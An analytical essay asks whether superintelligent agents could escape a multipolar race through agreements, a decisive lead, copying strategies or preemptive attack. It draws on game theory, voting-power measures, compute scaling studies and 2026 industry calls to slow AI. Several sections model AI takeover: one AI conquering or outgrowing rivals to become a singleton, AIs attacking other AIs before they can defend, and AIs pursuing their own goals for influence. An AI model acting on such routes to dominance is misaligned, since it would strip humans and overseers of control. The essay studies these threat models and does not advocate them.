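# Would superintelligent agents escape a multipolar dilemma? Intelligence, coordination and the power to steer events

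## The scenario that raises the question, and the argument to be tested

A multipolar world is one with several powerful actors, none of which can impose its will on the rest. The term comes up often in writing about the future of AI, because advanced AI may well be controlled by many governments and companies at once, and perhaps by AI systems acting for themselves. Much of the worry about AI is about whether AIs will do what their owners want. Another worry remains even if every AI is perfectly obedient. Each actor might get what it asks of its own AI, while the combined result is something nobody chose and nobody can change. This is a multipolar dilemma. If it comes from the limits of human minds, much smarter agents would find a way out, but if it comes from the situation itself, they would be caught in it too.

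The question comes from a work of fiction, L Rudolf L's *A History of the Future, 2025-2040* (2025), which imagines fifteen years of AI progress in deliberately specific detail, including model names, election results and robot counts. It was published in three parts on the blog No Set Gauge, then as a single post on the forum LessWrong on 17 February 2025. In the scenario, researchers learn in time how to control the goals of AI systems, and the AIs do not rebel. By 2040 robots do the work of about 4.5 trillion people, world manufacturing output is more than a thousand times its 2025 level, and AIs make effectively all the decisions. Some humans still own the assets on paper. They see the figures for their wealth and power rise, but they no longer understand what lies behind those figures and see no reason to stop the process.

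Competition keeps the process going. The United States and China each fear what happens if only the other pursues the robot boom. Members of the elite who would rather not compete become irrelevant, and people who do compete replace them. A few years earlier in the scenario, law, office politics and inertia give firms reasons to keep their human staff, but competition with each other, with fully automated firms and with foreign rivals puts them under growing pressure to cut those jobs.

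In the closing paragraphs, L Rudolf L gives the general mechanism. A thousand people give orders to a thousand AIs, and the AIs obey. Some orders lead to more power and others to less, and everybody enters the next round with whatever power the last one left them. After enough rounds, the outcome is determined by "what propagates fastest" rather than by the sum of what people wanted, and human wills only bend it. Obedience does not help much here, because an owner who diverts a tenth of each year's robots to something other than building robots will hold a shrinking share of the total, however faithfully the AIs carry out the order. L Rudolf L adds that people might bend the outcome further if they were still "load-bearing participants" in the struggle for power and could follow what was going on around them.

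That last condition puzzled one reader, who asked about it in a comment. Why should humans need to understand the world, if they can have AIs that are fully helpful to them? An owner who understands nothing could simply hand the understanding over to the AI. The reader saw three ways to make sense of the ending:

1. People can give the AIs only simple, easily measurable goals. An owner can order more factories, but cannot order an AI to work out what the owner would want on a better understanding of the situation, and then to do that.
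2. The AIs could take on such richer goals, but humans choose not to use them that way, or something prevents them.
3. The trouble has nothing to do with humans in particular. The world is too complex even for the smartest agents in it. Put the most superintelligent AIs of the day in the humans' places, and they would stay stuck in the same multipolar dilemma, with "just as little bending power as humans".

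The scenario does not settle which of these is right, but it gives slightly more support to the idea that people just don't ask for richer goals. It is hard to believe that the AIs of 2040 can handle only simple goals, since by then they hold even the most long-term and value-laden executive jobs. The owners, meanwhile, see their numbers rising and ask for nothing more. Even if one owner told an AI to preserve as many options as possible until the owner had worked out what to want (the commenter's example of a richer goal), that owner would still be in a race with all the others, and the AI would have to compete well enough to have any options left to preserve.

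The most interesting possibility is that superintelligent agents would be stuck too. If AIs can take only simple goals, the remedy is better alignment research. If owners fail to ask for the right thing, somebody can tell them. But if the situation itself is the problem, neither remedy would work, and the world could still drift even if AI research achieved everything people hoped for.

A superintelligent agent is an AI that far exceeds humans in nearly all cognitive tasks and acts to achieve goals. For the thought experiment to be a fair test, swapping such agents for the humans in charge must not change the number of actors, the division of power or how much the actors' goals differ. If the new agents all happened to want the same thing, the dilemma might well disappear, but not because of their intelligence. The swap also supplies two things the scenario's humans lack. The new agents presumably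 understand more of their world than the humans did, and that world certainly depends on their work, since AIs already do all of it. If they still cannot steer events (roughly, if events would go much the same had they wanted something else), then ignorance and idleness were not the real reason the humans couldn't.

The pessimistic reading contains two separate ideas. One is that the world is too complicated to steer. The other is that the agents' positions relative to one another keep them from steering it, however well they understand it. The comment conflates the two by claiming that the agents fail to escape because they do not understand the world well enough. A simple, standard piece of theory shows that agents can understand their situation completely and remain stuck in it.

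### The prisoner's dilemma

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) describes two bank robbers, Tanya and Cinque, held in separate cells. A prosecutor makes each the same offer. If only one confesses, that one goes free and the other serves serious time. If both confess, both get early parole. If both stay silent, both get token sentences. Each is better off confessing whatever the other does, so both confess, and both do worse than if they had stayed silent.

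The same structure fits two powers that must each decide whether to hold back or race in a robot buildout. The first number in each cell of the table is what Power A gets, and the second is what Power B gets. Higher is better, and the particular numbers are only for illustration.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A races | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B holds back, A gets 3 by holding back and 5 by racing. If B races, A gets 0 by holding back and 1 by racing. A does better by racing whatever B does, and the same reasoning applies to B. So both race and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by holding back. This result depends only on the order of the payoffs, which game theorists write as T > R > P > S, where T is the temptation to race alone, R is the reward for joint restraint, P is the punishment for racing together, and S is the sucker's payoff for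 holding back alone.

In the table, both powers racing is a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no agent gains by changing its own strategy alone. Both holding back is an outcome better for all, meaning that each power prefers it to the equilibrium. Economists call a move from the equilibrium to that outcome a Pareto improvement. When agents end up in an equilibrium that is worse for all of them than another possible outcome, they have a coordination failure.

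It is not clear how making the players smarter would help. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the argument for defecting requires only that each player know its own payoffs. Both players already understand the table and can see that 3, 3 is the better outcome. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, who devised the game at the Rand Corporation in 1950, had two colleagues play it a hundred times in a row, and the two did not settle into constant defection. But the mathematician John Nash replied that this was no evidence about what is rational in a game played once. Over many rounds a player can reward and punish the other, which changes the game.

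The table describes what happens under certain rules, the most important being that the players cannot make binding agreements, so it does not prove that clever agents are doomed. In an example from the same encyclopedia entry, Bill has a blue cap and wants Rose's red one, while Rose would prefer the blue. Each does best by keeping their own cap and receiving the other's, so a simple swap has the structure of the prisoner's dilemma, and any market has to overcome or avoid it. People of average intelligence still swap things every day, partly because they can call on the law. With a fine of 3 on racing in the table above, racing brings A 2 instead of 5 if B holds back, and −2 instead of 1 if B races. Holding back is then better in both cases, so the dilemma is gone without anyone becoming wiser. But someone has to be able to collect the fine, and in a multipolar world there is no authority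 above the strongest powers to do it.

### Singletons

In *What is a Singleton?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005) defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The agency can prevent any threat to its own existence and supremacy, and can control the major features of its domain, such as taxation and who gets which territory.

A world dictator would fit this definition, and so would a democratic world republic. A moral code that tells its followers to favour one another would also be a singleton, provided that enough agents adopt it and can check compliance well enough for holdouts to gain by joining. So would a convergence of values among all advanced individuals and cultures. A singleton may contain an enormous variety of agents with their own goals. According to Bostrom, every version can solve global coordination problems. Two of his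 examples of such problems are close to the scenario's ending: a race to colonise space that burns up the resources there, and evolutionary pressure that leads a population to a terrible outcome.

The definition of a singleton is broad enough that many superintelligent agents would form one if they reached a binding agreement about where things should go, even if none of them had conquered the others or given up its own aims. Asking whether such agents would escape the dilemma by agreement is therefore nearly the same as asking whether they would form a singleton that way. (*Multipolar Scenarios*, by Raemon and Dakara, defines a multipolar scenario as one in which no single AI or agent takes over the world, so a binding order among many agents might still count as multipolar.) Bostrom thought it more likely than not that intelligent life from Earth will eventually form a singleton by one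 route or another. The main support offered is a historical trend from hunter-gatherer bands through chiefdoms and city-states to nation states and international bodies. The trend is suggestive, but it has never reached the top level, which is the only one that matters here.

### The argument for escape

Many people who think about AI expect superintelligent agents to coordinate better than humans do. *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost*, a short forum post, takes this optimistic view. It says AIs will probably coordinate more easily and on a larger scale than humans can, for example by merging. Several AIs would combine their utility functions (numerical measures of how much each one wants each outcome), and a single agent would then pursue the combination. AIs that could do this would not need laws to keep the peace among themselves. The post presents this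 as likely and asks whether readers agree, so it is more a starting point than a fully developed argument.

A historical analogy gives the view some of its appeal. A band of hunter-gatherers who all rush to defend one child must look bewilderingly well organised to a tiger, and farming villages that can put thousands of soldiers in the field must look the same to hunter-gatherers. Superintelligent agents might look that way to humans. Humans are more intelligent than tigers, but farmers were not noticeably cleverer than hunter-gatherers. The step from foraging band to farming state was mostly a change in institutions, and it took thousands of years. The analogy therefore fits the hypothesis that intelligence is enough no better than it fits the hypothesis that agents coordinate better once they have the right mechanisms for it.

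To see where intelligence would have to do the work, it helps to write the argument out:

1. Some outcome within reach is better for all the agents than the one their competition will produce.
2. The agents understand the world well enough to find that outcome.
3. They can make agreements that bind.
4. Of the many agreements that might improve matters, they settle on the same one.
5. The agreement lasts, in spite of growth, newcomers and competition.

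If all of this holds, superintelligent agents in a multipolar world would escape the dilemma, in the sense that together they would decide where things go. This is a reconstruction, since neither the comment nor the post on merging sets the argument out in this form, and an optimist might word some of the steps differently. But escape by agreement seems to need all of them. Two agents that each care only about ruling alone may have no deal worth making. In the table above, both sides know a better outcome exists, but they fail to reach it because they cannot bind themselves. Agents that can bind themselves may still hold out for different treaties until it is too late to sign either. And a treaty among existing powers does not by itself restrain a power that emerges later.

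Greater intelligence plainly helps agents find the better outcome. It may also help them make binding agreements, if smarter agents can invent better ways of checking on each other. It is much less obvious that intelligence creates shared gains where there were none, or makes a skilled bargainer more willing to accept the other side's preferred terms.

An episode in the scenario shows how much the argument requires. In 2037 the United States and China launch high-speed weapons at each other's robot factories on Mars. While the weapons are still accelerating, AI diplomats for the two sides agree to split up the solar system, and the weapons cut their engines early, miss the planet and fly off into interstellar space. This is fiction and not evidence of what real AIs would do, but it is a useful illustration. Both sides preferred a division to a war over Mars, and their diplomats agreed on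 where to draw the line before the weapons could arrive. L Rudolf L does not explain what makes either side keep to the agreement. Three years later the machines are still spreading, and humans are still watching space go to whatever propagates fastest. The agreement settled who gets which planets but gave nobody control over what the expansion was for, so the two sides did not escape the broader dilemma.

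A single agent might escape the dilemma without coordinating with the others if it pulled so far ahead that the world stopped being multipolar. Bostrom describes one agency gaining a decisive lead through a breakthrough in AI or molecular nanotechnology, then using its superiority to keep everyone else from catching up. Such an agent would still need to understand the world well enough to steer it and to keep its position. But it would not need shared gains, binding promises or agreement on which treaty to adopt, because it would not be asking the others for anything. For the others, this would hardly count as an escape. Whether it could happen depends on how large a lead one agent could build before its rivals responded.

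## What it means to bend the course of events

Bending power is how far the course of events would change if an actor, or a group acting together, wanted something different. For example, an owner's bending power over the number of robots in 2040 is the difference between the number that results from the owner's actual goals and the number that would have resulted from other goals. If the two numbers are the same, the owner has no bending power over it. Bending power is always over a particular feature of the world, so an actor might have it over who owns which planets but not over what the planets are used for.

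The comparison also depends on what everybody else does in the meantime. Suppose two powers, A and B, push on some shared quantity, and the result is the sum of their pushes. Pushing takes effort, so each power closes only half the gap between the result it wants and the result it would get by doing nothing. At first both want zero, and neither pushes. Then A comes to want 12. If B's actions stay fixed, A pushes 6 and the result is 6. If B is free to respond, it pushes back because it still wants zero, and A pushes harder to make up for that. They settle with A pushing 8, B pushing −4 and a result of 4, so A ends up further from 12 despite pushing harder. Responses can also help an actor, if others copy what it does. Bending power is easier to calculate with others' actions fixed, but bending power with others free to respond matters more in a world of rivals.

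Intelligence, wealth and obedient servants can all help an actor bend the course of events, but an actor who has all three may still be unable to change what happens. An astronomer who can predict an eclipse to the second still cannot delay it. The owners in L Rudolf L's scenario have growing fortunes and AIs that carry out every order, but the machines would spread in much the same way if any one owner had given different orders. An owner who wants as many robots as possible gets them, but this doesn't prove that the owner has power, because the owner would have got them anyway.

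The commenter asked whether superintelligent agents would have as little bending power as humans, but did not say whether this meant each agent's own power or the power of all of them together. The answer can differ a lot between the two. One agent among a thousand equals can't expect to have much power of its own, however intelligent it is. It is harder to say whether the thousand together could change the course of events.

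### Voting and the power of one member

Individual power within a group is easiest to measure in voting. *Voting Power* (Napel, 2017) describes a council that decides by simple majority and whose three members hold 48%, 37% and 15% of the votes. Any two members make a majority and no member can pass anything alone, so all three have the same power, even though the largest has more than three times the votes of the smallest.

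The Penrose-Banzhaf index turns this into a number. With n voters, there are 2ⁿ⁻¹ ways the others can vote yes or no. A voter's index is the fraction of these in which the proposal passes if that voter says yes and fails otherwise. In Napel's council there are four combinations: neither of the other two members says yes, only the first does, only the second does, or both do. A member makes a difference when exactly one of the others says yes, so each member's index is 2/4, or one half. The index is bending power with the others' actions fixed, averaged over everything they might do.

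Napel also gives a formula that separates power from luck. If all combinations of votes are equally likely, the chance that a voter gets the result they voted for is ½ + ½ × the index. Members of the council get their way three times out of four. A voter whose vote never makes a difference still gets their way half the time, by luck.

The Shapley-Shubik index, the other well-known measure, is based on the order in which voters join the yes side. If they join one at a time, exactly one voter in each possible order turns a losing side into a winning one, and a voter's index is the fraction of orders in which they do so. In Napel's council the second to join is always decisive, so each member's index is one third. The two indices can give different degrees of inequality between voters, according to the tutorial *The Shapley-Shubik power index for weighted voting games*. Suppose a chair has 2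 votes, two other members have 1 each and a proposal needs 3. The chair then has three times as much power as each colleague by the Penrose-Banzhaf index (3/4 against 1/4) and four times as much by the Shapley-Shubik index (2/3 against 1/6).

A more important difference appears when a group becomes less able to act. Suppose ten equal voters switch from requiring six yes votes to requiring all ten. Each voter's Penrose-Banzhaf index falls from about 0.25 to 1/512, because a yes now matters only if the other nine also vote yes. The Shapley-Shubik index stays at 1/10, because it always divides a total of 1 among the voters. It measures how the members share power but not how much power the group has lost, so the Penrose-Banzhaf index is the better guide for the multipolar dilemma.

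This measure is still crude because it treats every voter as equally likely to say yes or no, independently of the rest. Real voters have lasting alliances and dislikes, and Abizadeh, in *How Much Power Does a Voter Have?*, argues that members of a permanent minority have less power than others even when their votes have equal formal weight. Felsenthal and Machover (2000) call for a unified approach to actual power and a priori power, which comes from the voting rule alone. A more important limitation here is that theorists generally assume a proposal passes if everybody supports it, and leave aside who will carry it out. In a multipolar world, agents can't take for granted that anyone will carry out a proposal they all support.

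### Three ways for nobody to steer

People who say that nobody steers the world may have any of three conditions in mind: dilution, inefficiency or drift.

Dilution is the mildest. Let a thousand agents each have a target for some quantity, and let the outcome be the average of their targets. An agent that raises its target by 100 raises the outcome by 0.1. If all thousand raise their targets by 100, the outcome rises by 100. No agent has much individual bending power, but collectively they have all the power there is, and they may be quite happy with the result. More intelligence for everyone might change what the agents aim for, but it would leave each agent's influence at a thousandth. The thousand shares add up to one, so no agent's share can grow unless another's shrinks. (Extra intelligence for only one of them might well change the shares.)

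In the case of inefficiency, all the agents could do better but don't. For example, ten agents hold one unit each. Each can keep its unit or put it into a common pot, and a bank triples whatever is in the pot and divides it equally among all ten. A unit in the pot becomes 3 units, of which the giver gets back 0.3. So every agent keeps its unit and ends with 1, although each would have ended with 3 if all had given.

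Each agent has power over the outcome but doesn't want to use it. A single giver raises the group's total from 10 to 12, which is a large effect for one agent in ten, but the giver ends with 0.3 and everyone else with 1.3. The agents also lack collective bending power, because the outcome stays the same even when their shared wish reverses. Suppose the pot pays for clean air, and the tripling represents how much the ten agents value it. They all wish that everybody would pay, but nobody does. If their tastes change so that a unit's worth of clean air is worth only half a unit to all of them combined, they become glad that nobody pays, and still nobody does.

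This problem has the same structure as the prisoner's dilemma, with more players. Dasdan (2026), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, gives two conditions that together guarantee it: each actor does better by defecting whatever the others do, and all of them would do better if they all cooperated than if they all defected. Among identical actors, the problem arises only if both conditions hold. Dasdan also draws on the economist Thomas Schelling's work to explain why the number of actors matters. If each actor bears only a small share of the harm it causes, adding actors shrinks that share, but the temptation to defect stays the same. The same is true of the pot, where a unit given returns 1.5 to the giver when there are two agents, so both give, but only 0.75 when there are four, so none do.

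If all ten agents were more intelligent, each would still get back only 0.3 for every unit it gave, and they would see more clearly that they lose by giving. Agents who cared about the group's total would all give, but becoming more intelligent doesn't require that change of goals. Smarter agents might, however, think of a new option, such as a contract under which each unit goes into the pot only if all ten do. An agent that signs loses nothing if another refuses, and gets 3 instead of 1 if everybody signs. So intelligence might help by changing the game, provided something makes the contract binding.

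Drift occurs when growth rates, rather than anyone's goals, determine the outcome. Suppose two kinds of robot factory start out in equal numbers, and one kind doubles every year while the other doubles every two years. After twenty years the fast kind outnumbers the slow kind by about a thousand to one. The ratio would be the same even if every owner preferred the slow kind but had no way to hold back the fast one. An owner may still have plenty of power in the short run, enough to have this year's robots build a cathedral.

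Drift can be efficient. The owner of the fast factories may be delighted, and there may be no alternative that everybody prefers. Drift also differs from dilution, in which the outcome still reflects what all the agents want, taken together.

More intelligence would stop drift only if the agents can regulate growth. If they can limit how fast factories multiply and stop anyone from evading the limit, growth rates start to depend on what the agents want, and the drift ends. If they can't, more intelligence will only help them predict the outcome more accurately. It could even make things worse, if the agents use it to design factories that multiply faster.

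### Markets, governments and treaties

Real arrangements often mix these conditions. In a market for bread, one shopper who switches to rice makes almost no difference, but if all shoppers switched, bakeries would close and farmers would plant more rice. That is dilution, and it shows that a group can have bending power without planning anything together. The same shoppers have much less collective power over smoke from the bakeries, because they may all want less of it while none of them finds it worthwhile to pay for a filter.

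An elected government gives the electorate a lot of power but each voter very little. Under the Penrose-Banzhaf assumptions, a voter among 1,001 has about a 1 in 40 chance of deciding a majority vote, and Napel explains that this chance shrinks with the square root of the number of voters. So for citizens to have equal influence in an assembly with one delegate per district, a district with four times as many people needs a delegate with twice the power. But even a fair assembly gives citizens power only over what their government controls, so the voters of a small country could all change their minds about the robot race and have no effect on it.

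A treaty among equals is a harder case, since each party can usually refuse to sign. Similarly, a permanent member of the UN Security Council can veto a resolution but can't pass one alone, because passing one takes nine of the fifteen votes and no veto from the other four permanent members. The parties to a treaty may therefore have great collective power to change things, but only when they agree. Because they can bargain, they are more likely to agree than if they voted at random. If they later want something else, their power depends on whether they can amend the treaty, since one that nobody can amend might keep their original wishes in force for centuries after they have changed their minds.

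### The calls to slow AI in 2026

The heads of the leading AI companies look at first like the ten agents with the pot. On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), an essay calling for slower progress in AI capabilities. It proposed three steps: independent evaluators inside each company, coordination among companies in democratic countries, and coordination with authoritarian governments. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the four biggest AI labs had endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. On 30 November Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind called for limits again. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reported that by then the labs had signed a voluntary accord at the White House, but there were no new laws and no real enforcement.

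The heads of the leading AI companies have their orders obeyed, but that doesn't make it easy for them to slow down. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) noted that the companies could in theory do so at any time, but that competition, profit and the White House's wish to stay ahead of China stood in the way. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reported that Anthropic had delayed the start of training its next model by at least six weeks, which Amodei called a very substantial delay when US rivals are rarely more than a few months apart. If rivals don't change their plans, this holds back one leading company. The effect on the whole field could be smaller if they respond by hurrying to take the lead, or larger if they slow down too.

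Amodei's strategy relies on other companies following Anthropic. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes telling recruits who joined because of a responsible practice to mention it to the companies they turned down, which then become much more interested in it. This is a chief executive's account of the company's own influence, but in one public case, Sam Altman said OpenAI would let in evaluators when Amodei committed Anthropic to doing so. Admitting evaluators is a much smaller sacrifice than giving up a lead, though, and Amodei concedes that being ahead also speeds up the field.

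The companies are in the position of the ten agents only if all of them prefer slowing together to racing together, and public statements are weak evidence of what companies prefer. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei called for a slowdown. David Sacks, an adviser to the US president, called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that large companies can afford to follow but startups can't. If he is right, the plan would benefit the leaders at everyone else's expense. The six-week delay is some evidence against this cynical reading, because it put Anthropic's own position at risk. But even the supporters want only a slower race. Amodei considers a pause undesirable, partly because he fears authoritarian states would build advanced AI first, and OpenAI's *People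 must remain in control of the future* defends commercial competition as a source of progress and a check on concentrated power.

To the extent that they do want to slow down together, a lack of understanding does not seem to be the main obstacle, since they have described the problem in print. Amodei asks for a law, on the grounds that nothing else can make every company comply. The episode shows that several powerful people can announce the same wish and still have little collective power to carry it out. It does not show that such agreement must fail, because eleven weeks is a short time in which to pass a law.

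If a law set the pace, each chief executive would have less control over their own company. But the pace would depend on a joint decision, and a different decision would change it. Escaping the multipolar dilemma means regaining this collective power to bend events, which need not give any single agent much power. A thousand superintelligent agents could escape by setting up a binding order that averages their aims, even though a change in one agent's target would move the outcome by only a thousandth as much.

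## Whether one agent could break the deadlock by pulling ahead

An agent's absolute intelligence is how well it can solve problems and carry out plans, while its relative intelligence is how its abilities compare with those of its rivals. Replacing human leaders with superintelligent agents would greatly raise absolute intelligence but might leave relative intelligence unchanged.

Suppose ten agents compete for influence, and each agent's share is its capability divided by the total capability of all ten. If they start out equal, each has 10%. If all ten become twice as capable, or a million times as capable, each still has 10%. If only one doubles its capability, its share rises to 2/11, or about 18%. If only one becomes a hundred times as capable, its share rises to 100/109, or about 92%, and the other nine have less than 1% each.

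So an agent could break the deadlock by pulling ahead, but in this contest it would need a very large lead. A smaller lead might be enough if influence rises more steeply with capability. For example, if influence is proportional to the square of capability, an agent that doubles its capability gets 4/13 of the influence, or 31%.

### How much a lead is worth

Nobody has measured the returns to capability in a struggle between superintelligent agents. Board games are a rough substitute, because researchers can vary each player's computing power (compute) and count who wins. For *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) trained about 200 AI models to play Hex, in which two players compete to connect their own sides of a board. A model with twice its opponent's compute won roughly two thirds of the time. Jones notes that a much simpler game, which is the contest above with two agents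 instead of ten, gives the same odds. Each player draws as many random numbers as it has units of compute, and the highest number wins.

Returns to compute are flatter in some other games. Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, found that playing strength in Connect Four and Pentago rises with compute to the power of 0.55, so a player with twice its opponent's compute wins only about 59% of the points. They calculate an exponent of about 1.3 from Jones's Hex data, a little higher than the two-thirds rule implies, and do not know why the games differ. The table shows what one agent's share would be against nine equal rivals if such exponents applied to the ten-agent contest.

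| Leader's capability, compared with each rival | Exponent 0.55 | Exponent 1 | Exponent 1.3 | Exponent 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 14% | 18% | 21% | 31% |
| 10 times | 28% | 53% | 69% | 92% |
| 100 times | 58% | 92% | 98% | 99.9% |

World politics may be nothing like Connect Four, and the exponent could differ between persuasion, trade and war. But depending on the exponent, the same tenfold lead gives an agent either a bit more than a quarter of all influence or nearly all of it, so calling a lead "decisive" makes little sense without some view of the returns.

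Extra compute may also stop helping at some point, as it did in both studies once the players were close to perfect. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) compares a developer whose spending on compute grows exponentially with one on a fixed budget, who benefits only from better hardware and algorithms. On any measure of performance with an upper limit, the gap between the two eventually closes, though it may widen first. For example, a cheap smartphone can now beat the world chess champion, so a supercomputer has no advantage for that purpose. If the measure has no limit, the gap normally persists. The exception is a measure that grows more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute, which is very slow.

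Influencing rivals is different from beating a fixed opponent. Fogelson and colleagues set aside contests in which the prize goes to whoever performs best, because even a tiny lead can win one. For example, two agents might both be able to design any machine anybody wants, but the slightly better one could still win every contract.

### Whether a small lead grows

If every agent doubles its capability at the same constant interval, a fixed lead in time gives a fixed ratio of capability. An agent six months ahead is twice as capable as its rivals if doubling takes six months, four times as capable if it takes three, and 64 times as capable if it takes one. In the simple ten-agent contest, the leader's share would be 18%, 31% and 88% respectively.

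The AI researcher Beren Millidge (2026), in *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism*, argues that many competing AIs are more likely than one dominant AI. For one to dominate, self-improving AIs would need to double their capability in much less time than the leader's head start over its closest competitor. When Millidge wrote in January 2026, training a successor commonly took three to six months, so a leader a few months ahead would complete only one or two rounds of improvement in that time. Obtaining chips and electricity also takes months or years. And if each round brings less improvement than the last, the rivals start to catch up. Millidge sees some evidence of such diminishing returns, because AI models need ever larger increases in resources for each further improvement of the same size.

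Millidge holds this view weakly, and may be right to, because an AI that learns new skills as it works, the way people do, would not have to wait for a new training run. *On the Baker-Anthropic Conversation, Power Acquisition and Escape Velocity*, a 2026 forum post, takes the possibility of a runaway leader more seriously. It notes that Anthropic's annual recurring revenue rose from $9 billion to $47 billion in five months, doubling about every two months. Higher revenue doesn't necessarily mean greater capability, and a company can't grow at that rate for long without running out of customers. But revenue can buy chips and staff, so a lead in one year can help pay for a lead in the next.

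Large human organisations eventually slow down because their members pursue their own goals and struggle to keep each other informed. AIs may suffer much less from this. One commenter on the post adds that copies of the same AI can probably coordinate better than AIs from different companies, which would favour whichever developer already runs the most copies. Millidge also expects large AI organisations to avoid many of the internal problems of human ones.

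Starting out equal would not do much to stop one agent from pulling ahead. Suppose ten equally brilliant agents share a limited supply of compute, and one happens to use its portion slightly better and uses the gain to get more. It can end up with most of the supply through a series of sensible steps. The others would want a cap, and every agent might accept one in advance if none knew who would pull ahead. But a cap on compute alone might just move the competition to data, algorithms or influence over the people who write the rules.

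### Attacking before rivals can defend

A leader may not need to outgrow its rivals if it can disable them. The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, in their draft paper *The Polarity Problem*, model this as a race between the first superintelligence and the second. Their model has four parameters, all of them lengths of time:

- Takeoff time runs from the moment an AI comes into existence until it acts on its own goals and is able to plan an attack or a defence.
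- Lag time is how much later the second AI begins its takeoff.
- Attack time is how long an AI needs after takeoff to plan and carry out an attack.
- Defence time is how long it needs to plan and carry out a defence.

The first AI can attack after its takeoff time plus its attack time. The second can have a defence ready after the lag, its own takeoff time and its defence time. The model assumes that takeoff takes equally long for both, so the first AI wins if its attack time is less than the lag plus the second's defence time. If an attack takes 100 days, a defence takes 50 and the lag is 51, the first AI wins by a single day. If scarce resources make both attack and defence take 50% longer, the attack takes 150 days but the defence is ready after 126, so both AIs survive.

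Somewhat surprisingly, takeoff time makes no difference in Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's model, because an attack succeeds or fails on timing alone, however capable the two sides are. Bostrom argued that the shape of the takeoff matters. In his example, an AI needs nine months to go from human level to a crossover point and only three more to reach strong superintelligence, so a project with a six-month lead would finish three months before its rival reached the crossover. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein accept that a model with probabilities of victory would have to take the shape into account. Such a model seems more realistic, since a defence that would stop an equal might do nothing against a much stronger attacker.

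Even in the simple model, the answer depends almost entirely on the inputs. Under one illustrative set of probabilities, in which the lag is probably a matter of months and attacks and defences take days, the chance of a single survivor is 92% or more. If attacks take about 30 days and defences 3, and the lag is 15 days, the chance is about 0.3%. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein expect a single survivor to be likelier if capabilities advance in large jumps, which would lengthen the lag, or if attackers have the advantage in cyberwarfare. They think attackers probably have this advantage when both sides invest little, because the defender is unlikely to find the same flaw as the attacker. With enough investment, the defender can find and repair nearly all the flaws.

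Several agents are more likely to survive when there are more competitors, partly because an attacker has to defeat every rival. An attacker with a 90% chance of beating each of nine rivals has only a 39% chance of beating them all, if the results are independent. They may be far from independent if the rivals run similar software, since one flaw could then disable all nine. Agents also have more reason to defend if they are unsure who is ahead, or if a failed attack would lose them valuable trade. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein expect the leader to attack if failure carries no substantial penalty. They mostly leave out bargaining because, they argue, a leader whose power is growing would struggle to make a credible promise not to attack later.

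Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively consider several surviving superintelligences safer for humans than one. If each has a 10% chance of sharing human values, a lone survivor would probably not share them, but about a tenth of a large population would. Humans could also join coalitions, as small states do. Humanity's expected influence is the same in both cases, because a 10% chance of total influence has the same expected value as a tenth of it. The argument for several survivors therefore depends on humans needing only a modest share of influence to do well, and on their allies being able to keep that share. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein concede that long wars between AIs could reverse the conclusion by making humans civilian casualties.

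*Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity*, a 2025 forum post, supports the same preference for a different reason. Its author guesses that an attempt by one country to dominate would have a three in four chance of ending in existential catastrophe, partly because the country would be too rushed to make its AI safe, while an attempt at shared control would have a one in four chance. Even if having several survivors makes the world safer, they would still have a multipolar dilemma to solve.

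### Copying the leader

Rivals might keep up by doing whatever the leader does. In *The strategy-stealing assumption*, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2019) examines the idea that any group can copy the strategies others use to gain influence, and so keep its share. The name comes from a proof that the second player can't have a winning strategy in certain games where an extra move never hurts. If there were such a strategy, the first player could make any move and then use it.

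Christiano imagines a world where an AI with its own goals controls 1% of resources and humans control the other 99%. Jessica Taylor argues that humans could divide into 99 groups, each as good at gaining influence as the AI. Each group should then end up with as much as the AI does, so humans should keep 99%. This argument protects large groups better than small ones, because a group with 1% of resources can't imitate one with 99%. If influence is proportional to the square of capability and the larger side acts as a single bloc, the smaller side's share falls from 1% to about 0.01%.

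Christiano and others discussing the post give several exceptions:

- Some goals are easier to delegate. It is easy to check whether an AI has made money and hard to check whether it has made life better, so AIs and institutions may work better for owners with the first kind of goal. Simple goals are also easier for a group to unite around.
- An owner may be unable to copy a strategy that is too subtle for the owner to understand, especially if the AI keeps deferring to the owner's mistakes.
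- Humans have to stay alive, and to stay in touch with the world without others manipulating them. An AI may have fewer such weaknesses.
- The contest is not zero-sum. A group can threaten to destroy things that others value, and some groups may actively want others to have less. A small group can also leave it to larger ones to pay for preventing a shared disaster.
- Most people want things besides long-term influence. If they spend resources on enjoying life now, they lose ground to anyone who invests everything.

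Replacing the humans with superintelligent agents would remove some of these exceptions, such as fragile bodies and the inability to follow a subtle plan, but not threats, free-riding or the wish to spend some resources now.

Even if the strategy-stealing assumption holds perfectly, each agent keeps its share of influence only by copying whatever gains influence fastest. An agent that would rather build cathedrals has to build robots like everyone else, and its wishes make no difference to what happens while the race lasts. It has real influence but can't use it for cathedrals without falling behind. That influence would become bending power if the race ended with the shares intact, but strategy-stealing alone does not end the race.

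### Victory for one, and the coalition that might prevent it

A large enough lead can end the dilemma for the leader, which becomes a singleton by conquest or growth if no binding order limits it. The other nine agents go from having little power to steer events to having almost none. They might be lucky and like what the leader does, but they would have almost no influence over it.

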